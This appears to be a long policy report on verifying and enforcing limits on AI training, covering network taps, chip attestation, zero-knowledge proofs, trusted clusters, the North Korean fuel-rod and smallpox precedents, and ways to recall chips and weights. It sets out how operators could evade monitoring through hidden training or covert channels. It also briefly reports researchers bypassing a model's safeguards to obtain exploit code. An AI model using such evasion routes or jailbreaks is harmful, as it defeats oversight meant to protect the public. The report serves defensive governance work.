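Even a perfect monitor of this kind could miss some training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at practice tasks are ordinary inference and can use most of the computing. A company could have its frozen model make the attempts in the monitored data center, then send the text to a much smaller hidden site that adjusts the weights of a copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable for governance. The verifier would therefore also have to know what data leaves the monitored data center.

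### Tapping the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The gateway hashes each message and sends the hash to the verifier, while the operator stores the message itself. The verifier can then pick hashes at random and have the operator supply the matching messages for a rerun. An operator that sent out a newly trained model could not show that the frozen model had produced those messages.

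The operator could still hide information in the timing of messages or in the technical fields that tell computers how to handle them. The gateway evens out the timing and overwrites the free fields with random numbers. If either side chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages of its own, so both take part:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other side a hash of it.
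2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers.
3. The gateway combines the two numbers into one.

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because it would no longer match the hash.

The operator needs to know that the gateway sends only hashes. An optical splitter diverts some of the light in the outgoing fiber, so the operator can read every bit that the verifier receives. Cankaya and colleagues stress that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, but they assume that someone watches the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

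Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of what the data center costs, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the cables inside the building would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site, even if the taps captured only a random sample of the traffic. These taps would show more than taps at the edge, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. But chips within a rack often communicate over copper cables, which a simple splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects that it would take at least a year before manufacturers could start making equipment that can.

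If there are taps only at the edge, a company could train a model inside the building and wait. It could then end the voluntary arrangement, unplug the gateway and start using the finished model the same day, leaving no breakout time. Regular memory wipes would limit this. The verifier could use the proofs of secure erasure from the first section to clear any half-trained model from each rack, and then let the rack reload only the approved weights. The method is more workable here because inspectors can determine how much memory a rack has.

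### Reports from the chips

A chip could also report what it is running, using the attestation described in the section on encrypted weights. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says this is attractive because the verifier gets its information from the chip instead of the operator. For the report's contents, Lucid Computing's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists hashes of the model's weights, the checking software, the surrounding programs and the settings. If the hardware runs only an approved program, and that program can serve the model but not train it, no reruns are needed.

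The check then depends entirely on the chip's manufacturer and its signing keys. A US regulator might trust Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector probably would not. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually show what chips are used for more precisely than any other method, though governments may first have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of attestation as near-term. The protected hardware is already in commercial use, and providers could adapt it to meet a legal requirement within two to three years. But the paper finds that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a service for inference, and that Amazon's and Google's main AI services do not offer it to customers.

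Ordinary chips already report some useful data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine such readings from Nvidia chips, including temperature, power draw and memory use, collected once a second. This does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a detailed profiling tool would make the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Kimpson cites a detector based on such readings that was 98% accurate, but it caught only 43% of one deliberately disguised form of light retraining. The operator also controls the software that passes on the readings, so the operator could falsify them unless something else protects them.

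Lucid's testbed combines several of these methods. A separate control board starts before the server, checks the server's built-in software and signs the power readings. The chips attest which model they have loaded, and a programmable network card limits and measures traffic. Another machine compares all of these records with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. The host institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. This is a better test than a company could run on its own product. Lucid warns that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack", since nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips.

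### What an inspector could learn

To rerun a request, a machine has to load the weights and read the prompt. An inspector who controlled that machine could steal the model, learn how the company makes it run efficiently, and read customers' private questions. A government's prompts could reveal military plans. Few holders would voluntarily let an inspector rerun requests under those conditions.

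The proposed solution is a small data center that both sides trust, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. Both sides would have to be able to secure it physically. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator enters the records that the verifier picked, and the site produces an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The site must give the verifier an accurate answer without releasing any of the operator's other information.

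The design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring instead of digital parts that both sides would have to trust. For example, each side could bring its own machine, and the site could release a result only if both machines agreed. The verifier's machine would have held the weights in its memory, so it would presumably have to stay in the building or be shredded.

The trusted cluster can report whether all 3,000 reruns matched in a single bit. A hidden leak would be more worrying, and its severity would depend on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to leak, while a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. A trusted cluster can therefore protect weights fairly well, but protecting ideas is much harder. The operator could reduce this risk by keeping its newest methods out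 of the code it submits, but only if it does not use them to serve the frozen model.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem, because they show that a computation is correct without revealing its data. The operator first turns the computation into a long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to the values in them. Roughly speaking, it then packs the equations into two polynomials that are identical if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the verifier tests a random point out of 2^64, a false claim will pass with a probability of at most

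10^6 ÷ 2^64 ≈ 5 × 10^-14.

Extra random numbers mask the operator's values, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights. Neither side has to trust a chip or a building, but someone has to check that the equations describe the model correctly.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. Suppose that proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it. A company that proved one token in a billion would need only 0.1% more computing, but it could fake three billion tokens before the chance of detection reached 95%. That may be tolerable if the concern is a large training run, but less so if a few stolen documents would matter.

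*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses this kind of sampling for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The operator commits to a whole run, then proves randomly chosen pieces of it. The proofs apply to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. The paper acknowledges that the proofs do not show that the original run took place on the company's chips. Like reruns, they also do not reveal work that the operator left out.

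### Six layers of checks

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log traces of what each chip runs | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
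| Analog sensors | Check that declared, reproducible work adds up to the total that the sensors imply | Needs trusted clusters and has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

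Baker and colleagues also divide verification into four tasks. Verifiers must confirm that declared work happened as described, that declared models meet the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no data centers are hidden. A cheater can choose the task with the weakest checks, but must still get past every layer that covers that task.

This is why it helps if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if a government ran its secret project with a small, loyal team that would not talk to anyone, whistleblower programs, interviews and informants might all fail together. If those three layers counted as one, the chance of missing the violation would rise to about 6%.

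The technical layers could also share a weakness. If taps and sensors both sent their evidence to the same trusted cluster, anyone who corrupted the cluster would defeat both. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for the methods themselves, but a government setting them up would also have to keep each layer's staff, suppliers and buildings separate.

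### How close the tools are

In 2025, Harack and colleagues found that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would need major investment to develop and install equipment. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical layers, which they think cheaters could probably get around until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

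The algorithms have advanced faster than the systems around them. Lucid cites a review by Amodo that rates the security of rerun machines, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as not on track. Nobody had begun hiring experts to attack a recomputation system. Lucid wants important parts of the technology to undergo such an attack within 18 months.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three thresholds, and expects that meeting any one of them would seriously hinder hidden training with current algorithms:

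- **Accounting for more than 95% of the computing.** Lucid aims to estimate computing from power readings to within 10%, so its power readings alone would not be enough.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** In an early test, Amodo reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched.
- **Leaving less than 0.01% of the output free for hidden messages.** The loose matching in the earlier example would leave about 0.03%, counting four bytes per token. Exact matching could plausibly meet this threshold, if it works on the software that large AI companies actually use.

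The post's author knew of no prototype that had reached any of the three. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a more recent survey by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI agents, similarly concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down, though better tools would allow them to restart.

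A company that wanted to prove a voluntary freeze could start with less. It could publish a hash of the frozen weights, commit cryptographically to its records every day, and let an embedded evaluator rerun a few thousand requests on site, so that the weights and prompts would not have to leave the premises. This would give good evidence that users were still getting the frozen model. To show that nobody was training a copy, the company would also have to give the evaluator access to its job logs, purchase records, and staff.

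## Sealed nuclear fuel in North Korea and the declared smallpox stocks

Most tools for checking running chips are still prototypes, but governments have kept other dangerous materials under outside inspection for decades. North Korea left about 8,000 spent fuel rods under international monitoring from 1994 to 2002, then cut the seals and expelled the inspectors. Since the end of 1983, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the smallpox virus. For custody, the rods are much like AI chips and the virus much like model weights, though both comparisons are imperfect.

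### How the rods came under seal

Spent fuel, which a reactor has already used, contains plutonium that a reprocessing plant can extract for weapons. North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon began operating in the mid-1980s, and History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) calls the reactor's design ideally suited to making weapons plutonium.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and concluded an inspection agreement with the IAEA in 1992. The agency could not confirm that the country had declared all its nuclear material, and in April 1993 its board found North Korea in breach of the agreement. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel rods from the reactor.

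The United States and North Korea defused the crisis with the Agreed Framework, signed on October 21, 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and related facilities, and eventually dismantle them. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001), it would receive new reactors of a different type by 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first one was built.

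The rods were well suited to custody. They were all in one place, the IAEA already had an inspection agreement, and North Korea lost no electricity by leaving them alone. The two governments also postponed the questions they couldn't settle. For at least five years, North Korea did not have to let the rods leave the country or let inspectors visit suspected waste sites, where they might have learned how much plutonium it had already made. The agency therefore monitored the declared rods for eight years but could not verify that the declaration was complete.

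The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the fuel rods were in canisters in a cooling pool. The IAEA had metal seals and 15 cameras at the frozen facilities, and inspectors worked there in pairs, usually for two weeks at a time. They normally announced a visit the evening before but could carry out a surprise inspection within an hour.

The theft of enough fuel for one weapon would have been easy to notice. The Independent reported that the rods contained enough plutonium for five weapons, so one weapon would take about 1,600 rods, or 20% of the stock. By the sampling rule in the first section, 14 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a loss of that size, while a 1% loss would require 299 checks for the same chance.

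### How North Korea ended the monitoring

In October 2002, the US government said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium can also be used in weapons, and the seals on the plutonium did not control it. The United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries in November.

North Korea then dismantled the monitoring in less than three weeks. These dates come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to the agency's board. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) describes the fuel movement.

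| December 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 | It cuts most of the seals at the reactor and disables monitoring equipment |
| 22 | It cuts all the seals at the pool that holds the 8,000 rods |
| 23–24 | It removes seals at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant |
| 26 | The IAEA reports that North Korea has moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor |
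| 27 | North Korea tells the agency that the inspectors must leave |
| 31 | The last two inspectors leave |

The agency could report most of this as it happened, but it could not stop any of it. Its inspectors watched North Korean officials cut the seals and turn the cameras to the wall, and the inspectors took the cut seals and the camera tapes home.

On December 24, with two inspectors still in the country, an IAEA spokesman said the agency did not know whether North Korea had disturbed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour (2002). Six days later, the agency told its board that it could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) warned that the original freeze might be impossible to re-create, depending on what North Korea had done since the inspectors left. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the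 rods, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

North Korea also argued that the freeze was legally part of its deal with the United States, so the inspectors' job had ended "automatically" with the freeze. The IAEA replied that the 1992 inspection agreement was separate and still binding, and sent a list of the seals and cameras that had to stay. North Korea ignored the list and later withdrew from the NPT.

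The IAEA was right to insist on a second legal basis, because that gave other governments a clear breach to respond to. AI companies and governments could likewise put inspection rights in a separate contract that stays in force after a pause ends. But North Korea's example suggests that such a contract would not stop a holder from expelling inspectors.

### Detecting a breach and preventing it

Seals are easy to cut but hard to replace without leaving a trace, so they can reveal a breach but not prevent one. They mainly deter holders that want to cheat in secret, and they did not deter North Korea, which was willing to be seen breaking them.

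Detection still helps if someone can respond in time. North Korea announced its plans nine days before it cut the first seals, and experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could extract the plutonium within weeks. Other governments therefore had some warning but few good options. The United States and its partners had stopped oil shipments, one of their milder penalties, before North Korea cut the seals.

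Moving the rods to another country would have done much more to prevent their use than sealing them, because North Korea could not have gotten plutonium from them even if it had cut every seal at Yongbyon. The Agreed Framework did require the United States and North Korea to dispose of the fuel without reprocessing it in North Korea, but only later. North Korea would probably have refused to give up the rods at the start, since they were much of its leverage.

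The arrangement was still worthwhile because it kept plutonium for about five weapons out of use for eight years. The Independent also reported that the CIA believed the reactor could make enough plutonium for one bomb a year, so the freeze may have prevented the production of enough for about eight more. Someone who wants time for safety research might reasonably accept an AI arrangement that fails after eight years, as long as the holder is not in a much stronger position when it leaves.

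### How the smallpox virus came to two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. By then, the main danger came from laboratories that still had variola, the virus that causes the disease. In 1978, about ten months after the last known natural case, Birmingham, England, had an outbreak linked to a laboratory.

The WHO had already started to look for the virus. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, its history of the campaign, the organization wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories in 1975. It also searched medical journals for papers by scientists who had worked with variola. It learned of 75 laboratories that had the virus, including one in China, which never answered the survey.

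The WHO asked most of the laboratories that held smallpox virus to destroy their stocks or send them to a designated center. Fifty-seven had done so by July 1977. The number of laboratories with known stocks fell to 18 at the end of that year, seven at the end of 1979 and two at the end of 1983. The remaining known stocks are at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a state laboratory in Siberia that replaced a Moscow center as the Russian site in 1994.

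The campaign succeeded although it relied mostly on requests. Laboratory directors had little use for the virus once the disease was disappearing, and the publicity after Birmingham made them more willing to give it up. South Africa's health ministry was among the last to object. It agreed after scientists copied the virus's DNA in separate, non-infectious pieces, which preserved most of what researchers wanted without the live virus.

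The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) counted about 450 samples at CDC and 120 at VECTOR. The WHO has both inventories on file.

### What the WHO inspects

Since 2007, the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, has required each laboratory to be inspected every two years. But WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspections at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspectors returned that October and again in November 2025, despite Russia's war in Ukraine and its poor relations with the United States.

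WHO (2018) describes a typical visit, to the CDC in May 2017. The team spent one of the visit's five days inspecting the high-security laboratory, the long-term storage area and related facilities. Only two inspectors could enter the storage area. The team read logbooks, examined the electronic inventory and chose an archived video of a transfer to compare with the written procedures. The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the inspectors could reach areas that are normally difficult to enter, but they did not see anyone work with the virus. Two representatives of VECTOR observed the visit.

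The inspectors mainly assess whether the declared virus is safe from accidents and theft. They describe an annual verification of the inventory by US regulators but don't mention a vial-by-vial count by the WHO. After the latest visit to CDC, in spring 2026, the WHO (2026) reported no issues that needed immediate correction.

Even a full count of the smallpox vials would not rule out that someone had made more virus. A scientist could thaw a sample, grow new virus from it and put the original vial back. The inspections cover only the two declared laboratories, so they would not reveal a vial in a freezer elsewhere.

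### Why nobody has destroyed the stocks

In 1986 a WHO expert committee recommended that the laboratories destroy the virus in October 1987. In 1994 the committee voted unanimously for destruction, with most members favoring June 1996, but the World Health Assembly postponed it until June 1999. That deadline also passed, and in 2002 the Assembly authorized "further, temporary, retention" because research on the virus was unfinished (*Smallpox eradication*, 2002). The Assembly endorsed retention again in 2024, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the next review as 2029 or sooner.

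One reason for the delays was that nobody could rule out hidden stocks. In 1995, advisers to the US government supported destroying the virus eventually, but wanted researchers to use it first to develop defenses against an attack with unregistered virus. They added that if the government could not give this research enough priority to finish within three to five years, it evidently needed neither the research nor the virus.

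The research took much longer but did produce results, so the delays had some justification. The United States approved tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, in 2018, and member states told the WHO that the work had helped during outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. But there is always another drug or vaccine to develop, and the Assembly cannot force either country to destroy its stocks. Many of the countries that had suffered from smallpox most recently wanted early destruction, but they did not hold the virus.

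An AI company that had promised to delete a dangerous model could similarly argue that its researchers still needed the weights to test defenses against stolen copies, and it might be right. A company that intends to delete a model should therefore set the date in advance and name someone else to decide whether it may postpone.

### The vials in a Maryland cold room

On July 1, 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved. He opened some cardboard boxes that were not his and found a glass vial labeled "Variola". The FDA (2016) counted 327 vials in 12 boxes, and six of the vials were labeled as smallpox virus. The labels dated from 1946 to 1964 and the building dates from 1968, so someone must have moved the vials there. The FDA never established who made them or how they arrived.

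CDC found live virus in two of the six vials. It destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

For more than 30 years, US officials could have honestly but wrongly stated that all the country's smallpox virus was in Atlanta. The FDA took over the building's laboratories from another agency in 1972, several laboratories shared the cold room, and no single person was responsible for its contents. The FDA did not make a complete inventory when the virus was consolidated around 1980, or when new rules on dangerous pathogens took effect in 2003.

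Similar mistakes had happened before. In the 1970s, virologists at several laboratories told the WHO they had no variola, then found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. A former WHO official told Medical Xpress (2014) that more was found in the 1990s at the bottom of a freezer in Eastern Europe.

The FDA has since searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing, and named a person responsible for each unit that contains hazardous material. Such a search makes a declaration more reliable, but not certain. *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) quotes the virologist Peter Jahrling as saying of laboratory stocks that "you could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it".

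### Where the comparisons fail

Fuel rods and chips are both countable objects that most holders cannot quickly replace, so the seals and cameras proposed for chips could show that declared chips are still in place. Spent rods can sit in a pool for years without losing their value for weapons, but idle chips earn nothing and become outdated, so a company with sealed chips would be under growing pressure to take them back. Unlike North Korea, which could not rent plutonium, the company could also rent other chips in the meantime.

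However, North Korea had to dissolve the rods and extract the plutonium in a large, known plant before it could use the material, while chips can be used as soon as someone reconnects them. The breakout time, which the next section covers, is therefore likely to be much shorter for chips.

A gap in monitoring is also harder to make up for with chips than with fuel rods. The IAEA said it needed to measure the nuclear material again to restore its knowledge of the rods. If the rods were still there, new measurements could show that North Korea had not extracted the plutonium. Counting chips after a similar gap could show that they were all present, but not whether someone had trained a model on them and copied the weights elsewhere.

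Smallpox virus and model weights take up little space, and anyone with a sample and the right equipment can make more. Even a perfect inspection of the declared stock therefore can't rule out another one. Growing the virus is much harder than copying a file, though, because it takes trained staff, living cells and precautions against infection. Samples can also die in storage.

Forgotten copies of weights may be easier to find than forgotten smallpox vials, because a company can search its drives for files with matching hashes, while the FDA's staff had to open boxes.

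The campaign to collect smallpox virus probably makes collecting model weights look easier than it would be, because most laboratories gave up stocks they no longer needed. A frontier model may be its company's most valuable product, and rival companies and governments would gain from being the last to have one. Collecting retired models, which have much less commercial value, would be a closer parallel.

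Destroying every vial would also not remove the virus for good, now that scientists have published its complete DNA sequence. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* noted in the 1980s that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, rebuild the virus from its copied DNA. WHO rules therefore prohibit any laboratory other than the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's DNA at one time. There is no comparable published record of a secret model's exact weights, so deleting every copy could make that model practically impossible to recover. But someone with enough chips and data could train another model with the same dangerous abilities.

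## Recalling chips, weights or access when conditions change

Recall means taking back or disabling chips or weights that a holder already has, or cutting off access to them. The IAEA reported within days that seals at Yongbyon had been cut, but it had no means of taking the fuel rods away. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to recall its two newest models three days after their release.

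### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations that use it to find flaws in software.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

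The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the public account of the cause comes mostly from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested on that case, including three from other companies, could write such code too.

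Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS notify an individual company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter, and it takes effect without a published rule.

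Both grounds are open to doubt. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power. The military intelligence regulation names specific countries, while the letter covered the whole world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

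Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

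Access to Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organizations, and a July article on Mondaq still described it as limited to approved US institutions. Anthropic no longer needed a license by then, so these limits apparently rested on its agreement with the government. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

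### Why the order worked quickly, and what it could not reach

Anthropic could comply within hours because customers never had the weights. They sent their questions to servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. The government therefore needed the cooperation of only one company, which was subject to US law. The recall didn't affect what customers had already obtained, such as saved answers or a list of software flaws.

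The order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone download the model and run it on their own hardware. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, and that users can train the models further to remove the built-in safeguards.

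The number of copies soon becomes unmanageable. According to Mondaq, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. Users also build new models from them, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did in June. Deleting the original would not affect those models.

A government could still close the main download pages and forbid cloud companies from offering the model. This would stop some law-abiding users, but not someone with a copy on a private drive. Khawam agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The two obvious chokepoints are the decision to publish and the supply of chips that can run the model.

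### Other ways to take something back

Most holders aren't in Anthropic's position, with the item on their own servers and a government nearby that can give them orders. The other means of recall depend on the holder to different degrees:

| Means | What it needs from the holder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to return or delete | Compliance, or assets that a court can reach | Cannot show that no copy of the weights remains |
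| Withdrawing a decryption key | Weights that have never left protected hardware | Does not affect decrypted copies |
| Chip license that expires | Chips whose built-in lock still works | Chips run until the current license is used up |
| Physical removal | Entry to the building | Slow for large sites |
| Financial penalty | Money that someone else can take | Returns neither chips nor weights |
| Sanctions | Nothing, but banks and suppliers must take part | Slow, and the holder may find other suppliers |

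**Contracts** suit leased chips best, because the owner can end the lease and collect the chips, with a court's help if necessary. Returning a copy of the weights is pointless unless the holder also deletes every other copy. Anthropic has no remote control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon's promise to delete them all.

A government can also change the legal terms on chips it has already allowed to be exported, as BIS did in its November rule on remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center may need new US authorization for chips it installed earlier if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Operators that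 already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license or face limits on future purchases, but their existing chips keep running either way.

**Physical removal** is reliable but slow. About 1,390 racks are needed to hold 100,000 chips. Each rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so moving them all would take about 100 truckloads, and a crew removing 50 racks a day would need four weeks. Cutting the power takes minutes, so it would be sensible to do that first and remove the racks later.

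**Financial penalties** work only as a deterrent. If a holder expects to gain G by breaking its promise, and the chance that someone catches it is p, a penalty F deters it only if

p × F > G.

With a gain of $10 billion and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter the holder. The holder could put this sum in escrow at the start, so that nobody has to sue for it. But very few companies could afford such a deposit, and a holder that expected a lasting lead over all its rivals might be willing to lose it.

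### Chip licenses that expire

A remote kill switch has an obvious weakness, which is that the holder can unplug the network cable. An expiring license avoids this because the chip stops unless it receives something new. It could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a counter into each chip, along with the public key of whoever will issue licenses.
2. The issuer signs a license that names one chip and a fixed amount of computing.
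3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is for this chip and has not been used before, and adds the allowance to its counter.
4. The counter goes down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops.

The issuer recalls the chips by not sending the next license. The chips don't need an internet connection, since the holder can load licenses from a memory stick. They don't need a trustworthy clock either, because they count the work they do rather than the days that pass.

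Suppose each license allows 10^21 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in real training, would use up a license in about 29 days. If 100,000 chips each had one full license when the issuer stopped sending new ones, the holder could still perform 10^26 operations. With five unused licenses per chip, the holder could perform 5 × 10^26, enough for a very large training run. The issuer should therefore send each chip a new license only when its old one is nearly used up.

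The lock depends on hardware in the holder's building, so a holder with a good laboratory might break it. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could make licenses for every chip. Chips without such a lock would need at least new built-in software, which the holder could refuse to install. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not require such a lock.

Nvidia's objection to kill switches also applies here, since an attacker who shut down the issuer would eventually shut down every licensed chip. Longer licenses would give the issuer more time to recover but would delay a recall by the same amount.

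### Splitting a key among five parties

A party that holds the only key can refuse to open the weights, open them secretly or lose the key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several parties. His method can let any three of five parties open the weights together, while any two learn nothing about the key.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. A real key is a number with about 77 digits, but a small one shows how it works. Suppose the key is 42, and that all results "wrap around" at 101, so that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. Whoever splits the key picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and forms

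f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

The first party receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on:

| Party | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

The third share, for example, is 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves 37 after subtracting 101. The first three parties can recover the key by computing

3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59,

and adding 101 gives 42. Any other three parties can do the same with different multipliers. If only the first two cooperate, each of the 101 possible keys still fits their shares, with a different third share for each, so they have learned nothing.

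Three of the five parties must agree to open the weights, so any three can block access by refusing. The parties can lose two shares without losing the model. If each party independently had a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least three would give in would be about 0.9%. The chances are not independent if three of the parties are in one country, because its government could order all three to hand over their shares.

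Splitting the key controls only its future use. Suppose three parties decrypt the weights for a laboratory in January, and the laboratory saves a decrypted copy. In June, all five parties refuse to decrypt them again. The laboratory can no longer decrypt the original file, but its January copy still runs. The person who split the key could also have kept the whole key, and nobody can prove that they deleted it.

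The parties can reduce the first risk by releasing the key only to protected hardware. They could also use a split key to sign chip licenses, with three of the five approving each new batch. This use is more promising because chips need new licenses regularly, whereas a holder has to open the weights only once.

### Whether a recall can come in time

A recall prevents the harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time.

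Breakout time starts when the holder leaves the arrangement or secretly begins to break it. Governments designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around breakout time, with limits on uranium meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

Consider a holder with 100,000 chips who starts a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. At an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the run takes

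5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. Suppose that monthly inspections discover the run after 30 days at most, governments need 45 days to decide what to do, and the chips' licenses then last another 29 days. The response takes 104 days in total, so the chips stop 41 days before the run would have finished.

That margin can easily disappear. With 300,000 chips, the run takes only 48 days. Better algorithms could cut the work by two-thirds within a year, according to the estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, and the run would then take 48 days on the original 100,000 chips. A holder that paused a run at 80% and kept the checkpoint needs only 29 more days, even without more chips or better algorithms. The rules should therefore be based on what the holder has already trained as well as how many chips it has. If the estimate of breakout time could be wrong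 by a factor of three, a response that takes 104 days requires an estimated breakout time of at least 312 days.

The November rule's 90-day deadline looks long by this measure. A Chinese company already renting 100,000 chips from a data center could complete 62% of the example run before the deadline.

Copied weights are a much worse problem because someone can make a copy in minutes and have the model running within hours. Governments can't detect a copy, agree on a response and carry it out in that time, and they may never detect it.

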